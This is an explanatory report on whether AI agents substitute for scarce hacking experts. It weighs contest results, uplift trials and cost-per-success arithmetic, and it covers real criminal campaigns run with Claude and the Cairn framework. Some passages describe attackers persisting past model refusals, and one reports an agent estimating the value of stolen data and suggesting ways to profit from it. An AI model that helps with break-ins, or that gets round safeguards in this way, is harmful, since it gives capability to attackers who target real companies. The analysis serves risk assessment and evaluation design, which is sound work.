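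The figure of 3.2 depends on how Hack The Box averaged its results. For each puzzle, it divided the share of AI-assisted teams that solved it by the share of human-only teams that did, then averaged the ratios. Suppose that 80% of AI-assisted teams and 40% of human-only teams solve an easy puzzle, while 4% and 0.5% solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, but the average AI-assisted team solved about twice as many puzzles as the average human-only team.

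Of the human-only teams, 54% tried and solved nothing, compared with about 27% of AI-assisted teams. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the puzzles and human-only teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Unlike in a randomised trial, teams chose whether to enter with AI, and those that took the trouble to connect an agent to the contest were probably more committed than the average entrant.

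The narrowing at the top could mean that AI improves results less for people who are already skilled. But if Hack The Box ranked all the teams together before selecting the top 5%, some narrowing was inevitable, because teams near the top of one ranking have similar scores whatever tools they use. If it ranked the groups separately, the top 5% of AI-assisted teams contained only about six teams.

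Only one team, a human-only one, solved all 36 puzzles, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. This is weaker evidence of human superiority than it seems, because eight times as many human-only teams took part. Even if both groups were equally good, the best team would be a human-only one 89% of the time. Every AI-assisted team failed to solve the same three puzzles, but this doesn't show that those puzzles required skills AI could not supply. If one in 200 human-only teams could solve such a puzzle, 120 equally good AI-assisted teams would still have a 55% chance of all failing it.

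The speed results vary by team and source, so they do not give a single human equivalent either. In the top 5%, AI-assisted teams solved puzzles about four times as fast as human-only ones. Across all teams that solved anything, AI-assisted teams were 43% faster by Hack The Box's median times, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Weak teams may explain part of this difference. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck repeating unproductive steps.

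By 2026, many of the best teams were using agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in that year's contest for corporate security teams, 17 of the top 25 had an account for an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. Hack The Box points out that this does not prove that agents improved the teams' results, and strong teams may have adopted them first. The agents' accounts earned 4.6% of all points, but this excludes any agent work that a person submitted from their own account.

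Fifteen teams solved every puzzle in 2026, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024, though the puzzles and teams changed each year. When so many teams finish, their order no longer depends on who can solve the hardest puzzle. A new contest also becomes harder to use as a human baseline. Most of the 25 teams ahead of an agent that came 26th in 2026 had agents of their own, so its rank would be weak evidence of how many people could match it unaided.

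### What the ARTEMIS prices measure

In the university experiment with ARTEMIS, Lin and colleagues paid professionals to test a real network, so the comparison was closer to a hiring decision than a contest is. The version of ARTEMIS that cost $59 an hour placed second, and the version that cost $18 an hour placed seventh, 0.2 points ahead of the next professional.

The human price in this comparison, $60 an hour, is a job site's estimate of the average US penetration tester's annual pay, $125,034, divided by 2,080 working hours. Lin and colleagues instead paid each participant a flat $2,000 for at least ten hours of work, which is $200 an hour for someone who worked exactly ten.

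Whether the AI or the best professional is cheaper per point depends on how the professional's time is priced. Ten hours of the better ARTEMIS configuration cost about $590 and earned 95.2 points, or $6.20 a point. The best professional earned 111.4 points. At the average wage, ten hours of their work would cost $5.40 a point, slightly less than the AI. At the $2,000 that Lin and colleagues paid, the work cost $18 a point, almost three times as much as the AI.

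The average wage is most misleading for short, urgent jobs that need a rare skill. It is what people of average skill earn in jobs they already have. An attacker who needs a particular skill this week must find somebody who has it, check that they are good enough and offer enough to make them put other work aside. If the search costs $5,000 and the specialist charges $200 an hour, a ten-hour job costs $700 an hour, while a full year's work costs just over $202 an hour.

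The experiment shows why the search can be expensive. Four of the professionals rated their overall hacking skill at eight out of ten, and they came first, second, third and seventh among the ten people. The one who came seventh runs a penetration testing firm and had found critical flaws in widely used software. Lin and colleagues learned who was best only after paying all ten, at a total cost of $20,000.

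The $2,000 payment is not a market price either. The researchers recruited through referrals and professional communities, and participants may have valued the chance to contribute to research. All received the same amount, although their scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. The $59 for the AI covers only the use of the models, not the work of building ARTEMIS or the time of the researchers who watched every run in case they had to stop it. An attacker, though, could use the published software and might skip the supervision.

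Comparing the agent with ten people also gives little information about how rare its skill is. If the ten were a random sample of penetration testers, beating nine of them would give a 95% interval of 56% to 99.7% for the share of the profession that the agent outperforms. ISC2's survey implied very roughly 110,000 security testers worldwide, so between about 300 and 49,000 of them could be better than ARTEMIS. The participants were volunteers, so the true uncertainty is larger.

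Equal scores can also come from different skills. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control system with a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS found it only when the researchers gave it hints. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an older server that none of the professionals broke into, because the professionals' web browsers refused to load its pages. An attacker who needed work done through a graphical interface could have relied on most of these professionals but not on ARTEMIS, whatever its rank.

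### One entry and many copies

Lin and colleagues object that contests don't measure what happens when one operator runs many capable agents at once. A contest awards points for a puzzle only once, so a hundred copies of an agent that solve the same 19 puzzles earn no more than one copy. Extra copies can still save time by working on different puzzles. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude this way in AI vs. Humans, and argues that adding agents is probably easier than finding more human experts.

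ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.8 sub-agents at once, so it could investigate a promising server while continuing other work. One of the best professionals noticed a vulnerable server early, moved to another target and never went back. But the test used a single network and a single score, so it measured only a small part of the advantage that Lin and colleagues consider most important.

Running more copies of a model cannot always make up for a lack of skill. In the student defence final, Anthropic's team had up to 32 agents and lost to six teams of eight students each. At PlaidCTF, Claude made many attempts and solved nothing. Copies help most when each one can already do the task and there are more tasks than people to do them.

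Suppose a buyer wants to test 100 networks, each of which takes ten hours, and ARTEMIS and a $60-an-hour professional do equally good work. Either option would cost about $60,000 in total. If the buyer could find only five professionals, the work would take them five weeks full-time, while 100 copies of ARTEMIS could finish in ten hours. If 100 professionals were available at the same wage, they could also finish in ten hours, and AI would offer almost no uplift.

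## Does AI give skill to people who lack it?

A hundred copies of an agent are of little use to an attacker if only an expert can run them. How far AI relieves a shortage of experts therefore depends on who can use it. AI can assist people who already have a skill, so that they work faster or make fewer mistakes, or it can supply the skill to people who have none. Only supplying skill adds to the number of capable actors:

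capable actors = people with the skill + people without it × share of them whom AI enables

Suppose 1,000 people can carry out an attack and 100,000 others would like to. If AI doubles the speed of the first 1,000, they can do the work of 2,000. If it instead enables 1% of the others to carry out the attack, there are 2,000 capable people. The total amount of work is the same in both cases, but in the second, half of it comes from newcomers, who may have different motives and targets. A would-be attacker who could never have hired one of the original 1,000 gains nothing from their extra speed, but might be one of the newcomers.

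AI can let people do things they haven't learned to do themselves. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study of people with no laboratory experience, reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where AI raises a beginner's own skills to the point of competence. In hacking, an agent may do the work while the beginner watches. If an AI company then closes the beginner's account, they lose the ability unless they can get another account or run a freely downloadable model, whereas a beginner who had learned the work would keep the skill.

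### RAND's trial with chatbots

RAND tested whether AI helps lower-skilled attackers in a randomised trial commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on three attack chains, each a complete simulated attack. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Some participants were novices and others had technical experience, in some cases in cybersecurity. Half of the participants could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked without AI.

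AI's estimated effects on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant in either skill group. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, even though they had eight hours. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. RAND calls this limited evidence that novices gain more.

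A statistically insignificant result from a trial of this size does not rule out a large effect. If 38% of 40 novices with AI and 20% of 40 novices without it finished the easiest chain, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about -1.5 to 37.5 percentage points, so AI might have had no effect or might have nearly tripled the completion rate. Almost nobody in either group finishes the harder chains, so their completion rates cannot show whether AI brought people closer to finishing.

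AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, without improving their work equally at every later step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not significant either. Random assignment is also less of a safeguard against bias here, because the comparison includes only people who finished. If AI let some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up, the finishers with AI were less skilled on average than those without it, and the true speedup was larger than the measured one.

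Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. An attacker using a model with weaker safeguards would have lost less time.

### The same challenges with agents

In April 2026, RAND's researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a computer by itself, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the models cost less than $20 for all the challenges together. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only to deal with programs that had stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude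 Code can now carry out attacks that most participants in the trial could not.

The results differ so sharply partly because the two studies measured different things. The trial measured how many people succeeded with a chatbot's help, and the retest showed that an agent could succeed when researchers ran it. For novices using an agent,

share who succeed = share who get the agent running × share who persist × share of runs that succeed

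The retest measured only the last factor, the share of runs that succeed. RAND recruited no new participants for it, so the first two factors are unknown. If 60% of novices got the agent running and 80% of those persisted, only 46% of novices would finish, even with 95% of runs succeeding. That would still be a far larger effect than any in the trial, since almost nobody finished the harder chains without AI.

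The models had also improved, and the agent no longer needed a person to carry out its suggestions. RAND changed both at once, so its studies cannot separate their effects. The student contest that Tang and colleagues observed suggests that relying on a person to direct the AI can hurt performance. Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 messages from players' chats with a chatbot and found that poor prompts and missing context often held players back more than the model's reasoning did. Novices tended to repeat a request in the hope of a better answer, which they call "answer shopping". The best autonomous agents wrote their own instructions and avoided these problems.

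Tang and colleagues found that skill in using AI made up for some missing knowledge of hacking. Players who knew little about hacking but had a lot of experience with AI scored competitively, while some with intermediate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few puzzles. However, they measured AI experience by how many security challenges a player had solved with AI, so the players with a lot of AI experience were not new to such problems.

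Money can also replace some of the operator's skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents' results improved by up to 59% when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The operator needed no particular technical skill for this.

The retest probably makes real attacks look easier than they are, because nobody tried to detect the agent or shut it out, and a novice might not know what to do if somebody had. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, though these cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are. They also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target, so not every result shows what an attack costs from scratch. On the other hand, the models in the retest are no longer the strongest.

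### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

Reverse engineering is a better test of scarce skill than an easy attack chain, because experts in it are hard to find. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, asked 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices to work out how two small programs worked. One program imitated a server and the other an encrypted file manager. Each participant had AI help with one program, chosen at random, and none with the other. The AI tools could summarise code, suggest names for its parts, identify known algorithms and look for vulnerabilities. The tools used models such as GPT-4o, which are now old.

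Participants explained in writing how an attacker could read a protected file, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The main measure was

understanding rate = score / minutes spent

Novices averaged 0.07 points a minute with AI and 0.04 without it, an improvement of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. Their rate with AI did not differ significantly from the experts' rate. Experts improved only marginally with AI, and the difference was not significant.

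The 98% figure may be too high. In a separate comparison of the groups without AI, Basque and colleagues give the novices' average as 0.06 points a minute, which would reduce the improvement to roughly 17%. The lack of a significant difference between novices with AI and experts also does not prove that they were equally good, particularly with groups of 24. Nor does a rate show whether an answer is complete. Someone who scores 4 points in 50 minutes has the same rate as someone who scores 8 in 100, but only the second person understands the whole program.

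The novices already had some skill. They reported two years of experience on average, compared with six for the experts, and scored 3.12 out of 8 without AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can assist people with some skill, but it provides little evidence about people with none. The result still matters for hiring, because an attacker who needed an expert might now manage with someone who has two years' experience.

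EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, explains why the experts gained so little. AI helped them recognise standard algorithms two to three times faster, but they often spent the time saved on the unfamiliar parts of the program. In about 20% of sessions, participants pursued flaws that the AI had invented, which made them take up to twice as long. Experts were among those most affected. This fits the smaller gains among top teams in Hack The Box's contest, although AI slowed some weaker teams there.

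Later in 2026, a team that included several of the same researchers gave the two programs to agents working alone. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, ran nine models five times on each program and scored their explanations out of 7. They compared the agents with the ten people who had the highest understanding rates on that program:

| Who analysed the program | Server program | File manager |
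|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Doria and colleagues could rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 trailed the best people by more than one point. These agents also finished about seven times faster on the server program and four times faster on the file manager. The agents' prompts described the challenge but suggested no strategy, so the operator supplied almost no skill. Some of the ten best people may also have had help from AI, since every participant had it on one of the programs.

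Gemini 2.5 Pro's low scores help explain RAND's opposite results. Gemini was one of the models available in RAND's trial, and even as an agent it did no better than the middle group of people. Giving the trial's participants agents instead of chatbots might therefore have helped much less than the retest suggests, at least with that model. Much of the change between the trial and the retest probably came from better models.

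The set-up still matters for weaker models. Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on the server program when it had to request pieces of code through a tool. It scored 6.8 when the researchers gave it all the code at once. An operator who knew to do this could get top-level work from a small, free model, while a beginner might conclude that the model was no good.

Both programs were also small, at under 500 lines of code each. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% to 39.1% of them, depending on the type, were too large to fit into a model's working memory of a million tokens. For those programs, someone or something has to choose which parts the model reads.

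### What a low-skilled attacker still supplied

In a real case, an attacker with little skill broke into companies that had their own defences. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes what researchers at OALABS learned from more than 1,000 sessions between the attacker and his AI agents. He often gave vague instructions of a few words. Claude then looked for exposed services and likely vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them and collected data. The logs document breaches of at least 14 companies.

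The attacker himself chose to attack, approved the direction of the work and kept going when an agent refused, which happened only ten times in all the sessions. He was also running the agents on somebody else's server, and his files contained several stolen copies of Claude, so he may have had some practice at breaking into computers, even if he lacked the skill to attack these companies unaided.

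The attacker was bad at avoiding detection. The server's owner noticed him and copied his whole working directory, which is how OALABS got the logs. He had asked Claude to help with his résumé, which gave his full name, and he later revealed his home internet address. The logs contain no sign that he made money. Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth and eventually suggested ways to profit from it, but he would still have had to find a buyer or extort a victim. AI seems to have given this attacker the skill to break in, but not the skills to stay hidden or make money from the break-in.

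OALABS learned of him because he was careless, so the case is a poor guide to how careful other low-skilled attackers are. It also doesn't show how many people with the same tools tried and failed. He may not have needed AI for every breach, because beginners have long used attack programs written by others. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such beginners were stuck when nobody had written the code they needed, and that an agent can now write it on demand.

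Other records suggest that he was not unusual in using AI, but they mix beginners with experts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes logs that hackers accidentally left online, in which people of all skill levels used AI to develop attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its examples include a politically motivated hacker and criminals who attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required several skilled operators a year earlier. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and one of the main ones involves suspected Russian state spies with their own malware. They could probably have done the same work more slowly without AI, so they don't add to the number of capable actors.

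In most of Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, though even that role may be shrinking. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found an attack framework that wrote and launched exploits for already patched flaws without human input. Such a framework takes skill to build but may take very little to use. Anthropic notes that anyone can download public frameworks that automate much of an attack.

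## When can many cheap attempts replace an expert?

A beginner who sets an AI agent on a target will often fail where an expert would succeed. If a failure costs a few dollars and nobody notices it, the beginner can try again elsewhere. Cost per success measures whether this pays. It is total spending on attempts divided by the number that succeed, or

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

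If an expert charges $5,000 per attempted break-in and succeeds half the time, each success costs $10,000 on average. If an agent costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $100 on average.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should report the cost per success next to the success rate, and gives two results for a leading model of late 2025. The model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. It solved a challenge that involved moving through a network in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. The second challenge cost about four times as much per success, despite its higher success rate.

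Part of that difference arises because the evaluators chose to let the model take up to 1,000 steps on the network challenge but only 100 on the cryptography one. Most of the money went on failed runs that continued to the limit, while successful runs of the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average. If every successful run had finished for less than $10, an attacker who stopped all runs at $10 would pay at most $240 per success.

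Low success rates also make the cost per success uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the result, the 95% interval for the true rate is 0.1% to 21%, and the cost could be from $190 to $38,000.

### Many targets

An attacker who wants 100 successes and doesn't care which companies they come from needs about 200 attempts by experts or 2,000 by agents. An expert attempt that costs $5,000 at $60 an hour takes 83 hours, so 200 of them would take one person eight years of full-time work, whereas the 2,000 agent attempts could run at the same time. Expert scarcity therefore matters little to this attacker once agents are available, even though each agent is much less likely to succeed than an expert.

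The agents use up more targets for each successful break-in. If only 500 companies are worth attacking and each gets one attempt, the agents will break into about 25 and the experts into about 250. Cheap attempts therefore suit attackers with a long list of similar targets, such as online shops.

A failure can also cost the attacker more than the attempt did. Suppose each failure has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an arrest or the loss of equipment, which the attacker values at $100,000. That adds an expected $100 to every failure. The agent fails 19 times for each success, so its cost per success rises from $100 to $2,000, while the expert's rises only from $10,000 to $10,100. Irregular thinks some attackers have little to fear from failure, because investigators struggle to identify them and public accusations do them little harm.

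### One watched target

An attacker who wants one particular company cannot move on to the next. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failure ends the campaign, for example because defenders notice it and close the way in. The attacker gets another attempt only if the last one failed and the campaign survived, which has probability (1 - p)(1 - q). Adding up the chances of success on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

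chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 - p)q)

This assumes that p and q stay the same and that the attacker never gives up. The agent probably has a higher q than the expert, because a careful person makes less noise, but the formula allows the two disadvantages to be separated:

| Attacker | Success per attempt (p) | Chance that a failure ends the campaign (q) | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
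| Expert | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| Noisy expert | 50% | 20% | 83% |
| Quiet agent | 5% | 5% | 51% |
| Agent | 5% | 20% | 21% |

Stealth can make up for a lot of missing skill. In the formula, the odds of eventual success equal the odds of success on a single attempt divided by q, so halving q doubles the odds. But to match the expert's 95%, an agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts would have to keep q to about 0.26%, or one failure in 380.

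Cost per success does not reflect any of this, because it is the same whether or not the companies are watching. The agent makes 4.2 attempts on average before it succeeds or the campaign ends, which costs $21. Since 21% of campaigns succeed, each success still costs $100. The expert's figure stays at $10,000. Against 100 watched companies, agents would break into about 21 for $2,100 and experts into about 95 for $950,000. If the attacker must break into one particular company, hiring the expert gives the higher expected profit when a success is worth more than about $12,800.

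Trying the agent before paying for the expert can lower the overall chance of success. If defenders who catch the agent also close the expert's way in, a single cheap attempt lowers it from 95% to 77%. An attacker with a valuable target and access to an expert therefore has a reason not to use a weak agent. Irregular makes a similar exception to its own metric for state groups that attack a specific live system when detection has serious consequences. In those cases, Irregular considers a high chance of success within a few attempts more important than cost.

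### When retries add nothing

If an agent has an independent 5% chance of success on every attempt, 59 attempts will succeed at least once 95% of the time, for no more than $295. But an average success rate of 5% can also arise when the agent always breaks into 5% of targets and never into the rest. One attempt on each target would produce the same result in both cases. With up to 59 attempts on each, the agent would break into 95% of the targets in the first case, with the attacker spending $100 per success, but only 5% in the second, at about $5,600 per success.

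Failures repeat when they have a common cause. The target may not have the flaw that the agent knows how to exploit, or the agent may lack a necessary tool. Copies of one model are especially likely to fail together because they have the same gaps in knowledge. For example, ARTEMIS needed hints to find a flaw in a graphical interface, so ten more copies without hints would probably have missed it too. Hiring ten people brings more variety, as the university experiment showed.

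An evaluator can tell these cases apart by running the agent several times on each task and reporting the results task by task. If the agent never succeeds, Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. If attempts are independent and cost the same, an evaluator who spends S dollars on many attempts without a success can be 95% confident that a success costs at least S/3 on average. That lower bound is about $3,300 for the $10,000 task and $0.67 for the $2 task.

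This lower limit applies to one agent at current prices. A better model may solve the task on the first attempt, and an attacker may have better tools than the evaluator. Irregular also points out that an unskilled attacker who cannot reproduce the evaluator's set-up will pay more for each success.

### The Cairn campaigns

Records of criminal attacks now show success rates close to those in the example. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026) examined control panels for Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. Given a target and a goal, the agents post what they discover to a shared board and decide what to do next, and the user can add hints. Snorre found more than 20 panels that were probably in criminal use and had been left open to anyone on the internet. One Chinese-speaking group appeared to run 14 of these panels, which together held over 1,100 attack projects. The group mostly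 attacked organisations in the US, Japan and Australia, apparently to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems. Much of its work seemed to be automated, including supplying the agents with lists of working online shops.

Snorre works for NorForge, which Sanabria describes as a consultancy that isolates AI agents from other systems, so it has a commercial interest in agents being seen as dangerous. Sanabria gives NorForge's figures as $4.17 per target, about $50 per breach and a 90% failure rate. At a 10% success rate, however, $4.17 per target would be about $42 per breach. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) gives counts that explain the difference. If the agents attacked 1,200 websites and breached 100 companies, their success rate was 8.3% and each breach cost $50. The whole campaign would then have cost only about $5,000.

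Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) estimates the costs at around $5 per project, which would raise the cost per success to $60. Even so, to match that, a person earning $60 an hour would have to average one company break-in per hour, counting time spent on failed attempts. Sanabria considers the campaign inefficient because the agents had to work everything out from scratch, and thinks that models running on the criminals' own computers would have cost less.

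The 8.3% is an average across websites, so it does not measure how likely a second attempt on the same site is to succeed. Sanabria says most of the flaws that the agents exploited were basic mistakes that are fairly easy to prevent. Many of the failed attacks were therefore probably on sites that had not made such mistakes, where a second run would have added little. The criminals also had less need to retry a site because they could attack another shop for $4.

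*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers using Cairn gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. That is a success rate of up to 53%, about six times the 8.3% in NorForge's figures for the same program. With only 19 known targets, the 95% interval runs from 29% to 76%, still far above NorForge's rate. The attackers may have chosen weaker targets, used better models or given more hints, and "access or data" may be a looser definition of success.

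Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reports another case, in which Cairn's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program after a day of failed attempts. If each failure had carried a 20% risk of ending the campaign, the campaign would have had only about a 1% chance of surviving 20 failures, so q was probably lower than 20% on this target. But the case became known because the attack eventually worked, and campaigns that defenders stop early are less likely to attract attention.

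All these records may overstate how clumsy AI-assisted attackers are. Snorre could study only people who had failed to secure their panels. He saw no obvious sign of state hackers among them and assumes that such hackers know how to keep a panel private.

### One vulnerable system in 84

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a campaign that shows how failures can share a cause. A Chinese-speaking hacker used an agent running on a DeepSeek model. In a May 2026 session, the agent listed 84 installations of a program for building AI applications and scanned them for a known flaw. The scan identified one as vulnerable, but the agent could not break into it because the attack required settings that the target did not use.

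If we treat the 84 installations as independent attempts, the agent's true success rate was probably below about 4%, but only for this flaw. Another thousand attempts on the same machines would have failed for the same reasons, while a different flaw might have given access to many of them at once. The agent did change its approach, comparing ten families of products and choosing a more popular program with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these and found three running vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a web form that worked without a login, and theirs required one. It then scanned more than 50 others and found no suitable form.

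Unit 42 considers the attack a near miss, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. A shared cause can make many attempts succeed, just as it made this attacker's attempts fail. If a popular program is insecure by default, one working method may succeed against thousands of installations. Ten failed attempts with ten different flaws are therefore better evidence of an agent's limits than ten with the same flaw.

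The same hacker had more success with conventional methods, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The manual attacks used different flaws, so the results don't fairly compare the agent with a person. Nobody can calculate a success rate for the manual attacks, because Unit 42's count of over 460 attempted targets covers both methods and the hacker had deleted a list of further targets. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks.

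Two other events in this campaign show that q depends on more than the target's defenders. OpenAI's safeguards refused some of the hacker's requests, and after continued attempts OpenAI disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign. The agent also mistakenly published the hacker's entire working directory, including passwords for AI services and lists of targets. If an attacker runs thousands of agents, any of them could make such a mistake, and one may be enough to expose all the others.

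### What would the human have cost?

The case for cheap attempts also depends on how much human experts cost. Wiz, a company that sells cloud security software, and Irregular have reported a cost of under $50 with AI and nearly $100,000 with human researchers, a ratio of about 2,000. At $60 an hour, $100,000 would pay for about ten months of full-time work. Researchers can earn that much far faster from bug bounties, since Google has offered $101,010 for a single flaw in its web services. But a bounty reflects the finding's value to the company as well as the labour involved.

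A ratio of human bounties to AI running costs would therefore compare the value of a result with the cost of producing it. A fair comparison of costs would include people's hours, their failed attempts, the AI's failed runs, and the work of choosing the target and setting up the agent. Both companies have an interest in a large ratio, because customers have more reason to buy their services if attacks have become cheap.

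### When the cheap attempt is also a good one

An agent that is both cheap and reliable removes the trade-off between price and quality. In December 2026, AISI reported such a result on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The cheapest run cost about $50.

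Because every run succeeded, the cost per success is the average cost of a run. The median may be lower than the average if a few runs were very expensive, but the order of magnitude is clear. For $168, an attacker could hire a $60-an-hour professional for less than three hours. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours for its earlier range, The Last Ones, and describes Zero Energy as significantly harder. It did not publish a comparison with human attackers on Zero Energy, so the cost of hiring a person to complete it is unknown.

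Success here came from better models rather than more attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. But an attacker using it would have had to pay for an unknown number of failed attempts, which the newer model made unnecessary. According to AISI, both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. A model that can look for a new approach when a known one fails is less likely to repeat the same failure.

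The test had the following conditions:

- **The task:** The network belonged to a fictional company that did sensitive commercial research. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of the Windows machines in the research department.
- **The defences:** Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
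- **The starting position:** A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards. AISI considers this equivalent to an attacker who already has a foothold.
- **The models:** AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled and without internet access.

The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. This gave the models less to search through, but also fewer ways in. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, more money or a human guide could improve it.

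With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% interval for the success rate under these conditions is 74% to 100%. At 74%, with q still at 20%, the formula for a watched target gives a 93% chance of eventual success, close to the expert's 95% and far above the weaker agent's 21%. But nobody was watching Zero Energy, and defenders can lower p itself by interrupting an attempt while it is under way.

The length of a run then matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing the agent and removing it. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would have a 45% chance of finishing before that happened, and one lasting 42.6 hours only an 11% chance. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have a 76% chance. AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection, but a faster model can be more dangerous on a watched network than a slower one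 with the same success rate in an unwatched test.

Irregular reached a less alarming conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This may not contradict AISI's result, because Irregular used different targets, and the missing protections and configuration mistake made Zero Energy less secure than its designers intended. AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks by someone who already has a foothold, which should show how much the mistake helped.

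Most criminals also cannot buy what AISI tested for $168. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity work and offers a more permissive version only to approved users, whom it monitors. An attacker would have to get past these controls or wait for a freely available model of similar ability, so the cost of a success would include the cost of access.

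## How can evaluations weigh availability, scale and quality?

An AI system's cost per success measures what an attacker pays for its work. It doesn't measure how much of the same work, if any, the attacker could have bought from people. Existing methods partly answer this question, though most were designed to estimate costs or harm rather than the scarcity of experts.

### Pricing each step of an attack

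*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster or more numerous. The same AI system can provide both. An agent that does an expert's work gives capability uplift to a gang that could not hire the expert, and throughput uplift to a state agency that already employs several.

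Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk is that attack steps that used to be expensive, slow or difficult become much cheaper, faster or easier. They propose to track this as statisticians track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a "basket" of typical attacks and updating the basket as attackers' methods change. Their basket contains seven types of attack, based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

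To find the expensive steps, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including WannaCry and the Equifax breach. The experts assumed that a person of median skill among Google's own specialists would do the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted working time into money at $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total cost:

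| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malware or exploit) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These shares limit how much AI can save by improving one phase. In an attack with the average shares, making weaponisation free would cut the total cost by 36%. Delivery's share would then rise from 8% to 13%, making it a bottleneck under the 10% rule. Even if the four most expensive phases became free, the total cost would fall less than sixfold.

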